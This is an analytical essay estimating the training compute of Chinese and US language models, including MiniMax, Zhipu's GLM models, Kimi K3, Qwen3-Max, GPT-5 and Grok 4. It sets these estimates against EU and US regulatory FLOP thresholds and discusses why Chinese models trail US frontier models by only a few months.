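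Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4–23.5%), almost the same as Zhipu's. Denain and Wu point out that this figure is too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's final training runs but still counts the research behind them in the R&D total. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told investors in August 2026 that text models were getting about four times the training resources of video models, according to *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. If the same split had applied a year earlier, removing video from both the final runs and the R&D total would give a share of about 15% rather than 12.2%.

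Denain and Wu discuss a theory that companies behind the frontier can copy what works and so spend less on experiments. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which would be one way to learn from a leader. But MiniMax's 22.6% only weakly supports the theory, because most of the gap between MiniMax and the other two companies comes from the guess about Hailuo, and Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's.

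Zhipu's $216 million covers only fees paid to outside compute providers. Zhipu also owns some hardware, so the true share of its compute spending that went to final runs is probably a little below 12.3%. The shares in this comparison also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers stop to debug and jobs fail, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

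### Later filings

Both companies have since reported half-year results, but neither gives R&D compute separately, so the shares cannot be updated. Total R&D expenses, which include salaries, have risen sharply. MiniMax spent $253 million on R&D in all of 2025, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. It spent $296.9 million in the first half of 2026 alone, up from $124.3 million a year earlier. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training.

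The filing also gives the company's total staff costs. Even if all of these were for R&D, at least $228 million of its R&D expenses in the first half of 2026 went on something other than staff, compared with at least $88 million a year earlier. Most of this non-staff spending was probably on compute.

Zhipu's R&D expenses grew more slowly, by 33.6% to 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million). Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to model training. Staff costs fell slightly, and the same calculation gives at least 1.65 billion yuan of other R&D spending, up from 1.10 billion.

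Post-training may account for some of that growth. Zhipu says it currently prioritizes post-training over making its models larger. Its GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and parameter counts as GLM-5.2 and differs only in the scale of its post-training, which Zhipu spent a month expanding. M1's RL stage, which used at most a few percent of the compute behind the model, is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers use for RL in 2026.

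## Undisclosed runs and the comparison with US models

For some of the largest Chinese models, outsiders have only one of the two numbers the rule needs. Alibaba has not published the number of active parameters in Qwen3-Max, and Moonshot has not published the token count for Kimi K3. Even developers who publish both numbers reveal little else about pre-training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores models on 24 disclosure requirements and gives Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 five points each, compared with eight for Meta's Llama 3.1.

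### Qwen3-Max and Kimi K3

Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, has over 1 trillion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.5e25 FLOP, with the label Speculative. Running the rule backwards gives the active parameters this implies:

1.5e25 ÷ (6 × 36 trillion) = 69 billion

That would be about 7% of a trillion parameters, which is plausible. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B activates 9.4% of its parameters, and the same share of Qwen3-Max would give 2.0e25 FLOP. Kimi K2's share of 3.1% would give 6.8e24 FLOP. Qwen3-Max probably passes the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, which it does if it has more than 46 billion active parameters, but Alibaba's figures aren't enough to confirm this.

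Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion but no token count. The result therefore depends on a guess:

| Assumed tokens | Calculated FLOP | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7e24 | Same as Kimi K2 |
| 35 trillion | 2.2e25 | Same as LongCat 2.0 |
| 50 trillion | 3.1e25 | A larger corpus |
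| 160 trillion | 1.0e26 | What 1e26 FLOP would require |

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also assume 35 trillion tokens, but they report 2.4e25 FLOP, a tenth more than the rule gives, and don't explain the difference. Attention is unlikely to account for it, because only 24 of K3's 93 layers use ordinary attention, which would add about 1% on texts of 4,096 tokens. They describe K3's compute as slightly more than twice LongCat's, which fits 2.2e25 FLOP better.

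Training K3 would pass 1e25 FLOP at just over 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its earlier model K2.5 on about 31 trillion tokens over two rounds, so K3 very probably passed 1e25 FLOP.

### Why better scaling efficiency adds no FLOP

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims a roughly 2.5-fold gain in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. If K3 took 2.2e25 FLOP, Moonshot would have needed about 5.5e25 to make an equally good model with K2's methods.

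The larger number, sometimes called effective compute, is useful for predicting a model's capability. But the legal thresholds are based on operations performed, and K3's chips performed only 2.2e25. Multiplying that estimate by 2.5 would wrongly put K3 more than halfway to 1e26.

Moonshot attributes the gain to several changes. Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, replaces standard attention in about three-quarters of the layers. Attention Residuals let a layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers, whereas a conventional model passes everything through one running sum. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain from Attention Residuals at 1.25-fold. If the gains multiply, the other changes must account for another factor of two.

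Higher sparsity can't explain much of that gain. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, a sparsity of 56, compared with 48 for K2, and Moonshot's earlier experiments found that the benefit was already shrinking at that level. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from the new attention mechanism, changes inside the expert layers, and better data and training methods.

### Later releases and an imputed outlier

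Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is close to K3 in size. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. If Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-Max, pre-training took 2.1e25 FLOP. The model would reach the EU's threshold at 17.5 trillion tokens, fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen2.5 in 2024.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shares K3's pre-training, but its post-training compute is undisclosed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". At eight operations per active parameter per token, each trillion tokens of RL attempts would add 8.3e23 FLOP, or about 4% of K3's assumed pre-training compute. If post-training used 40% as much compute as pre-training, as Epoch AI's figure for K2 Thinking implies, K3.1 Pro's total would be 3.1e25 FLOP.

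The one clue to the scale of K3's own RL is the number of sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the model attempts tasks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million of them for training and evaluation. If each hosted a single training attempt of 50,000 tokens, RL took about 2.1e24 FLOP, a tenth of the assumed pre-training compute. But the 50,000 is a guess, and the count includes the evaluation sandboxes.

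Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus shows how an estimate can go wrong when both inputs are missing. Epoch AI imputed 3.6e25 FLOP from its benchmark scores, more than the estimate for K3 on 50 trillion tokens. Direct calculation puts Zhipu's later GLM-4.5 at 4.4e24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. The move to a mixture-of-experts design could explain part of the difference, but the imputation may also be too high. If the error were as large as the one for DeepSeek-V2 in Epoch AI's test of the method, the figure for GLM-4-Plus would fall to 7.8e24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

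Epoch AI used the parameter count and dataset size of ByteDance's Doubao-pro to calculate its training compute at 2.5e25 FLOP, a better-supported figure for a large Chinese run.

### Estimates for US models

For most US models, the estimator has to start from chips, costs or test scores. These are Epoch AI's figures, except for Claude Opus 4, which comes from its list of models above 1e25 FLOP:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training FLOP | Label |
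|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1e25 | Likely |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5e26 | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Feb 2025 | 3.3e25 | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5.0e26 | Speculative |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 4.9e24 | Confident |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 6.6e25 | Speculative |

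The Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate is based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI converts to between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's earlier figure for Grok 3, 4.6e26 FLOP, differs from its later one by 1.1e26 FLOP, which is over four times Doubao-pro's total training compute.

The table omits GPT-4.5 because its imputed figure of 6.4e25 conflicts with the hardware evidence. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, which gives 9e25 to 4.2e26 at 30% utilization. The imputed figure would also mean that GPT-5 used slightly more compute than GPT-4.5, contrary to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, which argues that OpenAI put its effort into post-training for GPT-5 instead of a larger run. The same essay predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6,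 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Public compute estimates become scarce after GPT-5. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. For 2026 models, there are mainly rumours about size. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, and mentions estimates of around 3 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

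Even if the Mythos rumour is right, the model's training compute remains very uncertain. A 10-trillion-parameter model would take 7.8e25 FLOP if it activated the same share of its parameters as K3 and trained on 35 trillion tokens, or 3.0e26 FLOP if it activated a tenth of its parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens.

### How large the gap is

The models in this table all came out between July and September 2025, yet the ratio ranges from one to more than a hundred:

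| US model | Chinese model | US compute ÷ Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4.5 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | Qwen3-Max | 33 |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2 | 167 |

The first pair compares two open-weight models that their developers built to be fairly cheap to run. gpt-oss-120b was far from OpenAI's largest effort, so the comparison does not show how much compute either country could put into a training run. The second pair compares Grok 4, the largest known US run, with Kimi K2, which was not the largest Chinese model released around that time.

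GPT-5 against Qwen3-Max is a more natural comparison of flagships, but both estimates are Speculative. If their errors are independent, the 90% interval on the ratio extends a factor of about 130 in either direction. The evidence is better for older pairs. Llama 3.1 405B (3.8e25 FLOP) used five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B (7.8e24 FLOP). Both are dense models, released two months apart in 2024, and Meta and Alibaba published the inputs to these estimates. Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which was also released about two months apart from it, with an interval on the ratio of roughly 8 to 1,300.

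The choice of pair matters less for the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP:

| Position | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Above, calculated from parameters and tokens | Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Pangu Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Probably above | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Too close or too uncertain to call | LongCat 2.0, GLM-4-Plus | – |
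| Below on pre-training alone | Qwen3-235B-A22B, GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M1 | gpt-oss-120b |

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 1e26 FLOP to the government. Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably used more than that, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 may have, and no known Chinese run comes close.

### Is the gap growing?

In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the growth of the largest language models developed in China with that of models developed elsewhere. It fitted trend lines to the training compute of the ten largest models in each group at any given time. Compute had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021 for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold a year for the others. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers would take about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies a gap of roughly eightfold.

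The growth rates depend on the fitting method. Under Epoch AI's main fit, the gap widens by 66% a year. An alternative fit gave growth of 3.5-fold a year for China and 4.3-fold elsewhere, which widens the gap by only 23% a year. Eleven of the models had imputed compute, but Epoch AI found that including them made no noticeable difference.

By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) described the gap in training compute as having grown, "though not dramatically so". According to the essay, the largest runs don't always produce the best models, and Grok 3, Grok 4 and probably Doubao-pro used their compute inefficiently. It also describes companies' total compute budgets as more important and harder to observe. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

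Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much over the next two or three years, because of US export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that pre-training K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and, in theory, about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

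The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Since 2023, every top-scoring model has come from the US, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro. By that estimate, K3 trails by 4.4 to 5.3 months, at the short end of the historical range.

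A seven-month lag is plausible even for companies whose training compute was two years behind, because they can still use the latest methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and leading developers increase their compute 4.8-fold, their effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. A company with an eighth of their compute and equally good methods would be nine or ten months behind. To be only seven months behind, it would need methods about 1.7 times as efficient as theirs. On these assumptions, the main question is how Chinese companies keep up with US methods.

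The Chinese companies' own research is part of the explanation, as K3's architecture shows. But Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute improve their methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Some innovations also save proportionally more compute in larger runs, which favours the companies that can afford such runs.

Companies can also copy each other's ideas. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Ideas also pass from Chinese companies to US ones, more easily when the Chinese companies publish their methods in detail. Copying is slow if the new method requires another training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend most of their R&D compute outside final runs, so copying has not removed their need for experiments.

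Epoch AI considers training on rivals' outputs the most convincing explanation. DeepSeek tested the technique by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text from its own R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens can be enough for this kind of fine-tuning. For a model of that size, this would take 7.7e20 FLOP, around 0.02% of its pre-training compute. The student model's FLOP total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which can make the student look unusually efficient.

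Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, and Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this kind of distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. Smaller models retain less of the ability of the model they learn from, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored only 33.8% on the same test. Developers probably still need to do large-scale RL of their own.

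Some of the apparent catching up comes from the choice of tests. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from Artificial Analysis. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and scaling01 argues that developers can readily train for such tasks. But on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

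The ECI is broader, but it can still hide differences in efficiency. Grok 4 scores 147.4 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scores 145.3, a difference well within their error ranges. Yet Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute. Either xAI used its compute poorly or the benchmarks don't capture some of the capability gained from it, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

US companies also have models they have not released, or have released only to selected customers. These models affect how long China will need to match the best US model, but not the 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3, which measures how long ago a public US model reached the same score. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 puts its ECI score at about 161. If the trend up to July continues, a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after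 Mythos Preview's restricted release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from then would add six weeks.
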